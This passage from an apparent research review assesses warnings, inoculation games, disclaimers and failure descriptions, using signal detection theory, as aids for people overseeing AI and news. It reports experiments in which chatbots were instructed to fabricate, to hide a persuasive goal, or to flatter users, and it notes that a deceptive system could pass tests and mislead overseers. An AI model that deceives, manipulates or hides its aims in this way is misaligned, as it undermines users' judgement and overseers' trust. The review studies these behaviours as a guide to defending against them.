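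The largest test did find a significant improvement, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute to the choice of true headlines. The only two were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that the United Kingdom would leave the European Union in 2019. People rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game, and few warnings could have made them doubt such familiar facts. The false headlines were obscure, such as one about a delay to a season of *Game of Thrones*.

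In the smaller 2020 experiment, the true headlines were obscure too (one was about television ratings for the Super Bowl), and people gave true items the top rating about 10% of the time instead of 60%. With these headlines, the improvement disappeared. A test of overseers could go wrong in the same way if its good outputs were so obviously good that nobody would flag them, because the false alarm rate would stay low however suspicious the overseers became.

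The explanation is plausible, but these data are a weak basis for firm conclusions on either side. Most of the experiments used two or three true items, so any estimate of how people treat true news depends heavily on the particular headlines.

### Scoring discernment

Many researchers score discernment by subtracting people's average rating of false news from their average rating of true news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, like Guay and colleagues, consider it essential to take account of true news when judging such interventions, and this score does. But it can rise when people only become more suspicious.

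Suppose people call 50% of false headlines false and wrongly reject 7% of true ones, which gives a d' of about 1.5. If a warning lowers their threshold for calling a headline false by half a standard deviation and d' stays the same, they will call 69% of false headlines false and reject 16% of true ones. The gap between the two shares grows from 43 to 53 points, so the warning appears to have mostly reduced belief in false news, even though people discriminate between true and false headlines no better than before.

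Police line-ups are a real example. Researchers long thought that witnesses did better when they saw the people in a line-up one at a time instead of all together, because this reduced mistaken identifications more than correct ones. In 2012, Mickes and colleagues applied signal detection analysis and concluded that witnesses did better when they saw everyone together.

Measuring only belief in misleading content is even worse. It has the same flaw as counting only planted errors, and a larger sample doesn't fix it. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it.

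Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people fall for misinformation for different reasons and that interventions should match the reason. A general warning may well help a person who believes nearly everything, but someone who is already doubtful and can't tell good sources from bad ones needs a different intervention.

### Replies and larger analyses

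The researchers behind the games took the criticism seriously. Leder and colleagues ran six experiments to see whether feedback would prevent undue scepticism. In their first experiment, all participants played *Bad News*. Some of them then rated further headlines, said which manipulation technique each one used, and learned whether the headline was real and whether they had been right. A week later, people who had received feedback were better at recognising both false and real news than people who had only played the game. In four further tests inside *Bad News* and a similar game, adding feedback improved discernment mainly by making people more accurate about real news. Signal detection analysis confirmed the gains. (In those four tests, people played with or without feedback at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

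This suggests that the game made people suspicious and the feedback taught them when suspicion was justified. An overseer who gets feedback only on missed faults would not learn when suspicion is unjustified. Feedback on wrongly rejected outputs may matter at least as much, but providing it requires someone to know which outputs were good.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more inclined to doubt everything. If this holds, Clayton's result does not generalise to inoculation, and adding examples to a warning can prevent the distrust that a bare warning produces.

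*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint from the same year, combines individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reports the opposite result. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge information false, without improving their ability to tell true information from false. Reminders to think about accuracy changed neither. Paying people for correct answers improved their ability to tell the two apart but did not change their overall tendency to judge information false.

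The two meta-analyses have samples of similar size, but only Simchon's is mainly about inoculation. According to the preprint's supplement, its main analysis included 729 inoculated people out of 19,260, and its largest included 2,711, plus 1,466 who also received feedback. The researchers converted ratings into "true" or "false" verdicts, treated the midpoint of odd-numbered scales as missing, and excluded participants with missing values. About 28% of the data were lost overall. Studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* usually use a seven-point scale, so this procedure would remove people who were unsure, even though a warning's effects might include changes among those people. Simchon's analysis is the stronger of the two on inoculation.

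Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the 33 experiments all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as unrealistic examples of misinformation, adding more experiments from that group won't remove it. Stafford contrasts them with Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected their own data and found that interventions made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true information from false.

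The most worrying flaw in the *Bad News* experiments may be that the researchers wrote most of the false items to illustrate the techniques that the game teaches. Someone who has just learned that conspiracy theories are a warning sign should do well on a headline written as an example of one. A higher d' on such items reflects real learning, but it only shows how well people recognise faults whose signs they know. False news without those signs might fool them as easily as before. Similarly, a reviewer taught only about emotional language and fake experts might be no better at catching an AI that misleads by leaving things out.

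*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation about accuracy made people only slightly better, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. Judgments of true statements, including those that argued for delay, changed too little to matter, so the inoculation apparently didn't produce general distrust.

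In June 2025, before Simchon's results appeared, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, were assembling raw data from many laboratories for another signal detection analysis. They wrote that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people discriminate or just make them more sceptical. Such an analysis could settle more of the dispute than further experiments from the same group. For now, the best reading is that a warning with worked examples can improve discrimination on the kinds of fault it illustrates, particularly with feedback, while a general warning mostly lowers the threshold for doubt.

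The result on payment deserves more attention than it has received in this dispute. Unlike a warning, payment gives people a greater stake in being right. But the incentive groups contained only 1,246 people, and it is unclear from the preprint's summary how the money helped, though it may have made people think harder.

### One quiz question on Instagram

Social media users can swipe past a warning that laboratory participants would have to pay some attention to. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation in this harder setting in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second video as an advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The video warned them about emotional manipulation and gave a made-up example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

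Between one and ten days later, some users saw a poll in their feed that asked them to identify the manipulation in an invented headline from two possible answers. Of 403 people who had watched the video, 59.6% chose correctly, compared with 38.2% of 403 who had not, a difference of 21 percentage points. In an earlier field experiment on YouTube, similar videos improved recognition by only about 5 to 10 points.

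But the poll had only one headline, which was manipulative, so people could have answered correctly either because they had learned to recognise manipulation or because they had learned to suspect it everywhere. The result is therefore compatible with no improvement in d'. If the video only lowered people's threshold for calling a headline manipulative by 0.54 standard deviations, correct answers would rise from 38% to 60%, as they did. The same shift would raise the share of people who call an honest headline manipulative from, for example, 20% to 38%. Showing other users one honest headline in the same format would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

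A single item also can't show whether people would recognise manipulation in a different headline, or any technique other than the one in the video. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that naming a technique is only a first step towards resisting it, and that a message can be emotionally charged without being fallacious. For example, climate change is a serious threat, and some communicators may use fear to get people to act on it. A viewer who treats fear as proof of falsehood would wrongly judge such a message false.

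The comparison between the groups also has problems. Instagram's advertising tools don't allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months and reserved people born in April, July and October for the control group. That is a sensible substitute, but they then polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those who saw the advertisement, and applied no similar filter to the control group. People who watch that much of a video about manipulation may already have been better at spotting it. Even if the video caused the whole difference between the groups, the average gain across everyone the campaign reached would be less than 3 points if the other 88% learned nothing.

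The result among people who actually watched the video is more relevant to an employer who can require reviewers to watch a training video. The main problem is then that the test had no honest headline, so the employer can't predict how much good work the reviewers would start to reject.

### How quickly the effects fade

Many overseers get their warning once, when they start the job. Whether the warning still affects them weeks later depends partly on what happens in between.

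The two longer experiments in the table tested this for *Bad News*. In one, people rated headlines immediately after playing and again after one, five and thirteen weeks, and they remained more ready to call news false throughout. In the other, people took no test between the first one and a follow-up after nine weeks, and by then the shift was no longer significant. The repeated tests probably kept the effect from fading. People's ability to tell true news from false did not improve significantly at any point in either experiment, so the effect was mainly increased suspicion.

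Later work led by Rakoen Maertens at Oxford compared inoculation formats. IFLScience quotes the researchers as finding that text-based inoculations can last about a month, while the effects of games and videos lost statistical significance within two weeks. An effect can lose significance without dropping to zero, especially when many people leave a study. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* notes that up to 60% of participants had dropped out of one of the experiments by day 30.

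Discrimination and suspicion may also fade at different speeds. In the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, the estimated effect of inoculation on d' was 0.22 lower after four weeks than immediately afterwards, while its effect on the criterion had barely changed. This estimate rests on few inoculated people, but if it is right, people could forget how to recognise the tricks and stay suspicious. Suspicion had faded by nine weeks in the *Bad News* experiment, but that doesn't contradict the estimate, because the follow-up came five weeks later.

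The Instagram campaign seems to be an exception. Five months after the video, 66.4% of the viewers who answered the poll chose correctly, compared with 44.0% of the control group. van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short lesson about a single technique is easier to remember. They also mention that fewer viewers answered this time (244, against 432 in the control group), and that these may have been the more motivated ones. A simpler possibility is that the video caused only part of the gap. If people who watch such videos were already better at the question, their lead would persist and look like a lasting effect of the video.

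Reminders can make the protection last longer, apparently by helping people remember what they learned. Faunalytics reports that booster sessions improved recall of the lesson but did not reliably increase people's motivation to defend themselves against misinformation. A reminder of what a fault looks like may therefore help more than a reminder of how serious the threat is.

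## Experiments with warnings that a chatbot may be wrong

People should be less likely to forget warnings about chatbots, because these usually appear on the screen next to every answer. The most common warning is a one-line disclaimer, but researchers have also tested short lessons about how chatbots fail, accuracy figures, and descriptions of the cases a system tends to get wrong. In the more informative experiments, people had to decide whether to use an answer, while in others they only rated it.

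### A line under the answer

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues asked 419 people to rate answers from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each person saw six true answers, six with subtle fabrications and six with blatant ones. For Napoleon's height, for example, the true figure was 1.69 metres, the subtle fabrication was 1.63 and the blatant one was 2.18. For 212 of them, every answer carried the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

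The warning lowered the average rating of blatant fabrications from 2.56 to 2.30 and of subtle ones from 3.29 to 3.13, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). True answers averaged 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it, whereas blanket distrust would have lowered their ratings too.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured decisions instead of ratings. They gave 400 online workers two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus. For one group of about 100, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

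Neither paper reports d' or c, so the values in the table are new calculations from the published averages. Each cell gives the figure without the warning, then with it. In the first two rows, flagging means rating an answer as inaccurate, and in the last two it means not following conflicting advice, so the rows aren't comparable. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

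| Task | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers, subtle fabrications | 25% → 32% | 9% → 8% | 0.70 → 0.93 | 1.02 → 0.94 |
| Rating answers, blatant fabrications | 48% → 57% | 9% → 8% | 1.32 → 1.59 | 0.70 → 0.61 |
| Reasoning questions | 44% → 56% | 34% → 29% | 0.26 → 0.70 | 0.28 → 0.20 |
| Counting by eye | 39% → 47% | 20% → 26% | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.36 |

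On the jars, the reminder made people reject more of both the bad and the good advice, and they were no better at telling the two apart. On the reasoning questions, it made them reject more of the bad advice and slightly less of the good.

Both results are fragile. For the jars, d' also rises somewhat under a stricter or looser definition of following the advice, although Bo and colleagues found no significant improvement under any definition. The gain on the reasoning questions comes from only two questions and was just significant (p = 0.04), and final answers were not significantly more accurate. People who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, so it isn't clear that they checked more. They did seem to have a better sense of when they were wrong, since their confidence rose less after they followed bad advice than after they followed good advice. No other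 group showed this difference.

The study by Nahar and colleagues had more participants, and d' (a measure of how well people tell false answers from true ones) rises even if "unsure" ratings count as flags, though then only by about 0.1. But two thirds of the answers in the study were false. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were false, half subtly and half blatantly, and people flagged answers at the same rates as in the study, the warning would raise the number of false answers they caught from about 18 to 22. Warned readers would also flag about 76 of the 950 true answers.

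The researchers in that experiment got the false answers by telling the model that it would win a game by making up believable falsehoods. The answers therefore fit the definition of deception used here, even though the warning mentioned only inaccuracy. A plain disclaimer can apparently help against deliberate fabrication, at least when the model is weak. Warned participants also clicked "dislike" on fabrications more often, but they did not click "like" significantly less, which matters if a developer uses such clicks for training.

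In a third experiment, a disclaimer seemed to have no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu had 186 medical students choose between two diagnoses for each of three cases (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 2026). After each choice, the students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and 15.3% of the time without it.

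The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so this behavioural experiment could not measure hits or false alarms, and the students had nothing to find by checking. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give to an adviser, which left the warning little room to lower it further. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The word "fail" in the paper's title is too strong for this result.

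More forceful wording may not help. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* from the German research centre TRR 318.

### Disclaimers that readers take as honesty

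A disclaimer might also make a reader trust the system more. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs on finance, health and AI, and collected 378 ratings. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. In written comments, some respondents took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

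These comments are the main evidence that a disclaimer can backfire, since the survey's trust ratings compare topics, not paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Respondents also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinions, and its placement made no significant difference. But even paragraphs with no disclaimer averaged 3.12 out of 5 for influence, compared with 3.40 for paragraphs with a bold one, so the question can't have measured influence well.

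Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. One took a low-confidence label on an answer as a sign that the chatbot's makers were being open with her. Another said that high confidence would mean the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A third would use the labels to decide how much research to do himself, which is closer to what a designer would want.

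The same researchers then tested confidence labels and source information on 5,151 people, who rated answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators had small effects on the ratings, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

Readers can reasonably take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, since a company that admits its product makes mistakes may well deserve more trust than one that denies it. The danger is that they also trust the particular answer they are reading more, although the disclaimer contains no information about it. Their p in the checking rule, the believed chance of a fault, would then fall, and they would check less. No experiment here has shown this happening in people's decisions. Bo and colleagues worded their reminder as the chatbot's own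 admission that it might not have complete information, and people who saw it followed bad advice less often on both tasks.

### Short lessons about chatbots

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on ChatGPT's limits with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen students spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, described its limits with screenshots of real errors, and gave tips for using it. The other 17 read only a short introduction to ChatGPT. All the students then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

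Students who had read the lesson rejected 51% of the wrong solutions, compared with 44% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected significantly more of the correct solutions (37%, compared with 19%). Calculated as in the table, d' was 0.37 with the lesson and 0.73 without it, and c was 0.15 with the lesson and 0.51 without it. So the lesson lowered the students' threshold for rejecting an answer and may have made them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

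Students' use of wrong solutions fell by 7 percentage points, but with so few students the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −13 to 27 points, so the lesson may have helped more than it appears. Puppart and Aru doubt that the students simply developed an aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced their use of wrong solutions. In a group this small, however, the 7-point fall is compatible with aversion.

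The students' own answers suggest that they often rejected a solution without finding what was wrong with it. Across both groups, they rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. Thinking for longer did not seem to make them better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more correct ones, perhaps because the extra time made them doubt both kinds.

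Other lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson helped students better regulate their use of a language model in a science task.

Practice at finding an AI's mistakes can lead people to underestimate the AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of them first worked through eight examples, looking for faults in the AI's advice and explanations and getting feedback after each one. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The AI had been wrong in half of the practice examples, and people who saw its weaknesses early came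 to underestimate it. Feedback improved discernment in the news games described earlier, but feedback on a sample with too many errors can make trainees overestimate how often the AI is wrong.

A lesson for users can also change what the chatbot writes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five ways to make a chatbot less agreeable, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism. The other group learned five general tips for writing clear requests.

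After the sycophancy lesson, the chatbot was much less likely to put a user's wrong items in the same positions the user had chosen. But it repeated just as many of those items overall, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. The group that took the lesson had also started with more copied positions, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. Koyuturk and colleagues did not measure how often people rejected good suggestions. Their comparison also can't show the effect of mentioning sycophancy, since both groups heard it mentioned.

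In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tried to influence an earlier decision, whether to ask the chatbot at all. They showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images. Both lessons lowered people's stated intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, and neither changed their intention to ask less risky ones. This response is more selective than general distrust, but it concerns intentions and leaves open how people would judge the answers they got.

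### Telling people how accurate the system is

Lowering people's trust helps only if they trusted the system too much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. Telling people how good the system is, and letting them raise or lower their trust accordingly, might therefore be more useful than a warning.

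Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, ran an experiment with an AI lie detector. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick the one telling the truth. They did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The AI was right about 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the group, and only some participants learned how accurate it was.

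With the worst AI, people who didn't know its accuracy did worse than they had alone, while people who knew it relied on the AI less and avoided this loss. With the middling AI, neither group did better than it had alone. With the best AI, people did significantly better than alone, and they relied on it about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that participants expected an AI about as good as the best one, so they learned something new from the accuracy figure only when the AI was worse.

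An accuracy figure is still a general warning, since it does not identify the wrong guesses. But unlike "may make mistakes", it doesn't push everyone towards suspicion. For a good adviser it left reliance where it was. This is what decision theory predicts for information that brings p closer to the true error rate. (The wording may matter as well, as the experiments on stating error rates and accuracy rates for automated aids suggest.)

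Participants still did not make full use of the accuracy figure. An AI that is right only 20% of the time is worse than guessing, so its choice is evidence against the contestant it picks. On that evidence alone, each of the other two has a 40% chance of being the real one. People who knew the figure seem mainly to have gone back to their own judgment, which prevented the harm but did not take advantage of the AI's errors.

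The main practical difficulty is knowing how accurate a system is. A developer can measure accuracy on a test set, but the system may do much worse on the cases its users bring. A deceptive system might also do well on tests and mislead users elsewhere, in which case an honest report of its test results would make overseers trust it too much.

### Describing where the system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, went further and told people which kinds of case an AI got wrong. For example, one description said that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. If the filter classifies about 90% of all emails correctly, someone who reads this description should raise their estimate of the chance of an error on a marketing email from 10% to 53%, about a tenfold increase in the odds. They should also lower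 their estimate for other emails to below 10%.

In one experiment, 225 people detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. A third worked alone. Another third had advice from an AI and were told that it was 90% accurate. The rest had the same advice and the same figure, but also saw a description of the AI's accuracy whenever a case belonged to one of two groups that the AI handled badly, as 10 of the 30 cases did.

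The descriptions could make people more accurate in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on cases that came with a description, and they tended to rely on the AI more on cases that didn't. A disclaimer that appears on every answer could hardly produce the second effect, which is the opposite of blanket distrust. People's decisions changed, but their ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly.

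The benefits varied between tasks. Descriptions added little when people could already see that the AI was wrong. Knowing that the AI was probably wrong also did not help people correct its answer if they couldn't work out the right one themselves. The test may have favoured the descriptions somewhat because a third of the cases came from groups the AI handled badly. The 90% figure therefore probably overstated the AI's accuracy on the cases people saw. Each combination of task and condition had only 25 people.

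A warning can point to a particular place in an answer without giving people much help in judging whether the answer is wrong. Bo and colleagues also tested a version of the advice that highlighted the words the model had been least sure of as it wrote. On the reasoning questions, people with the highlights rejected 62% of the bad advice, up from 44%, but also 48% of the good advice, up from 34%. The highlights mostly made people more inclined to reject any advice (c fell from 0.28 to −0.13), and only slightly improved their ability to tell bad advice from good (d' rose from 0.26 to 0.36). This is probably because a model can be unsure which word to use next without being unsure of its conclusion.

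Failure descriptions can also cover only failures that somebody has found. Cabrera and colleagues suggest them for failures that developers know about but can't easily fix. People may rely on the AI more in cases where it has a failure nobody has noticed, because no description warns them.

### Why the results differ

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer. It separates three things that a warning might change: scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Someone can be sceptical without checking, check without finding the error, or reject an answer without checking it.

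All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers therefore often see only that people used less of the AI's advice, and have to guess why. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed. They find descriptions of where a system fails more promising, though there is little evidence so far.

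The experiments probably disagree partly because some tasks gave participants more evidence to check than others. In a reasoning question, the text that settles the answer is on the screen, and a suspicious reader can reread it. In a photograph of a jar of beans, most of the beans are hidden. The same reminder improved discrimination on the reasoning questions but mainly lowered the threshold for rejecting an answer on the jar task. The Estonian students could check a solution only by solving the puzzle themselves, and most of them failed to solve it even when they had rightly rejected ChatGPT's answer. In the terms of the checking rule, q (the chance that a check finds the fault) was low, so a warning that raised p could do little except produce more rejections.

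The evidence on visible errors only partly supports this account. Of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, 58% said they had recognised fabrications by logical errors, and blatant fabrications were much easier to catch than subtle ones. But the warning improved d' by almost the same amount for both, 0.27 and 0.23. If warnings worked only by getting people to notice obvious mistakes, the gain should have been clearly larger for blatant fabrications. Perhaps even the subtle fabrications were exaggerated enough for a reader who was looking for errors to notice.

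How often people already follow the AI matters too. The medical students followed it only about 15% of the time, while participants in the jars-of-beans experiment followed most of the advice they got. Some of these differences may also be noise, since the Estonian experiment had 36 participants and the reasoning task had two questions.

An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving everyone the same answers and warning but only half of them a usable source. Blanchard and colleagues point out a similar gap in the studies they reviewed, none of which compared topics where errors are common or serious with topics where they aren't. It is therefore still an assumption that people check more where they know a chatbot tends to fail.

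## Experiments with warnings that a chatbot is trying to influence its user

In 2026, several teams tested warnings that, unlike disclaimers about mistakes, give users a reason to question the purpose of a chatbot's answers. Some warned users that the chatbot might be trying to persuade them, and others that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Warnings about persuasion cut the chatbot's influence by about half. Warnings about sycophancy lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had no clear effect on how much it influenced them.

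### Warnings about persuasion

The 48% reduction that Orchinik and Rand report combines two experiments. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a chatbot that used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

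The effect looks smaller in points. Unwarned people moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, and the warnings reduced this movement by about 2 points. That isn't 48% of 8 because the two calculations weight the issues differently. Some of the 8 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and these experiments counted a milder answer as movement towards the chatbot. Warnings can't prevent this, so they may have removed more than 48% of the persuasion.

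In the second experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, and the specific warning, which also revealed the side the chatbot would argue, reduced it by 3.5. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to show that the two warnings work equally well. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of about 3 points in either direction, so the specific warning could have been nearly twice as effective as the general one, or barely effective.

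Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a plain AI label with a warning that also showed the chatbot's instructions. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It was told to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. A third of the participants saw no label, and a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

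Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. There is good evidence that the label had practically no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat an effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically zero, and the 90% interval for the label's effect ran from about −2 to 2. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

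Participants may already have suspected that the chatbot aimed to persuade them, because all of them were told that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Only the last group learned that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal, and this sign of bad faith might account for much of the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the disclosure's parts. If the concealment mattered most, a chatbot that openly argues for a position might lose less of its influence.

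People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a label, so they didn't resist by leaving early. This fits the idea that recognising an attempt at persuasion leads people to look for objections. But the researchers asked about arguing back only after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the resistance.

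In the experiments with dice, disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made people more likely to take the worse die. Disclosure had the opposite effect here, perhaps because people don't mind disappointing a chatbot. The source of the warning may also have mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put it on the survey page, outside the chatbot's messages. In the dice experiments, disclosure was less harmful when it came from a third party. Disclosure by the chatbot itself might have a different effect.

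The chatbot also could not adapt to the disclosure, because its server received no information about which one the user had seen. In Cain's experiment with jars of coins, human advisers exaggerated more when they knew that their conflict of interest had been disclosed. A company that has to display such a warning might well mention it in the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot could then change its tactics.

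### Labels about sycophancy

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, for example one in which they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Each of the 2,610 participants sent it eight messages. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat:

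- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A sycophancy label, which said that the chatbot was AI and that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The sycophancy label with a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both sycophancy labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is unrelated to the d' of signal detection). But no label significantly affected how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

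A non-significant result can mean that a label does nothing, or that the experiment was too imprecise to tell. To separate these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues decided before collecting the data that a label would count as having no meaningful benefit only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its benefit was below d = 0.15. The table applies this rule to their published intervals. A positive effect means that people saw themselves as less in the right or were more willing to repair the relationship.

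| Label | Outcome | Effect (d) | Upper end of interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | In the right | 0.05 | 0.15 | On the limit |
| AI only | Repair | 0.03 | 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
| Sycophancy | In the right | 0.08 | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Sycophancy | Repair | 0.06 | 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Sycophancy and harm | In the right | 0.09 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Sycophancy and harm | Repair | −0.01 | 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

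Only two of the six comparisons clearly meet the standard for no benefit, and one of those concerns the plain AI label. Three are inconclusive, and the result of the sixth depends on how the researchers rounded the figure. The title's claim that labels do not shift the AI's influence is therefore stronger than the paper's own standard supports. The abstract's more cautious claim that the labels do "not reliably reduce" the influence is accurate.

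The two sycophancy labels are similar enough to combine. A rough calculation that assumes equal group sizes gives an effect of about 0.09 on people's belief that they were in the right, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The effect on willingness to repair the relationship is about 0.03, and the upper end of the interval is about 0.12. So the labels probably did little to change willingness to repair the relationship, but it is still unclear whether they made people less sure they were in the right.

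The evidence that the labels affected people's opinions of the chatbot more than they affected its influence is also weaker than it looks. The sycophancy label lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08. Only the first effect was significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The label that mentioned harm provides stronger evidence of a difference, because it lowered trust but left willingness to repair the relationship almost unchanged.

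Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions. This result makes it less likely that such labels help much.

### How different the results are

The persuasion warnings seem far more successful than the sycophancy labels partly because the researchers measured influence differently. Orchinik and Rand reported effects as a percentage of the attitude change, while Ibrahim and colleagues reported them in standard deviations. When Orchinik and Rand's published results are converted to standard deviations, the general warning's effect is at most about 0.15 in each experiment. An effect of 0.15 is the smallest that Ibrahim and colleagues considered meaningful, and it isn't much larger than the effects of 0.08 and 0.09 on people's belief that they were in the right.

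Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they asked about people's attitudes before and after the conversation. Starting attitudes explain much of the variation in final ones, so adjusting for them makes a warning's effect easier to see. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the conflict only afterwards, so differences in how guilty people already felt added noise.

Their experiment also had no group that talked to a balanced chatbot, so the share of the sycophancy's influence that the labels removed is unknown. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be a 45% cut if the sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 0.2, but only an 11% cut if the replies raised it by 0.8. A 45% cut would be almost as large as the cut from the persuasion warnings.

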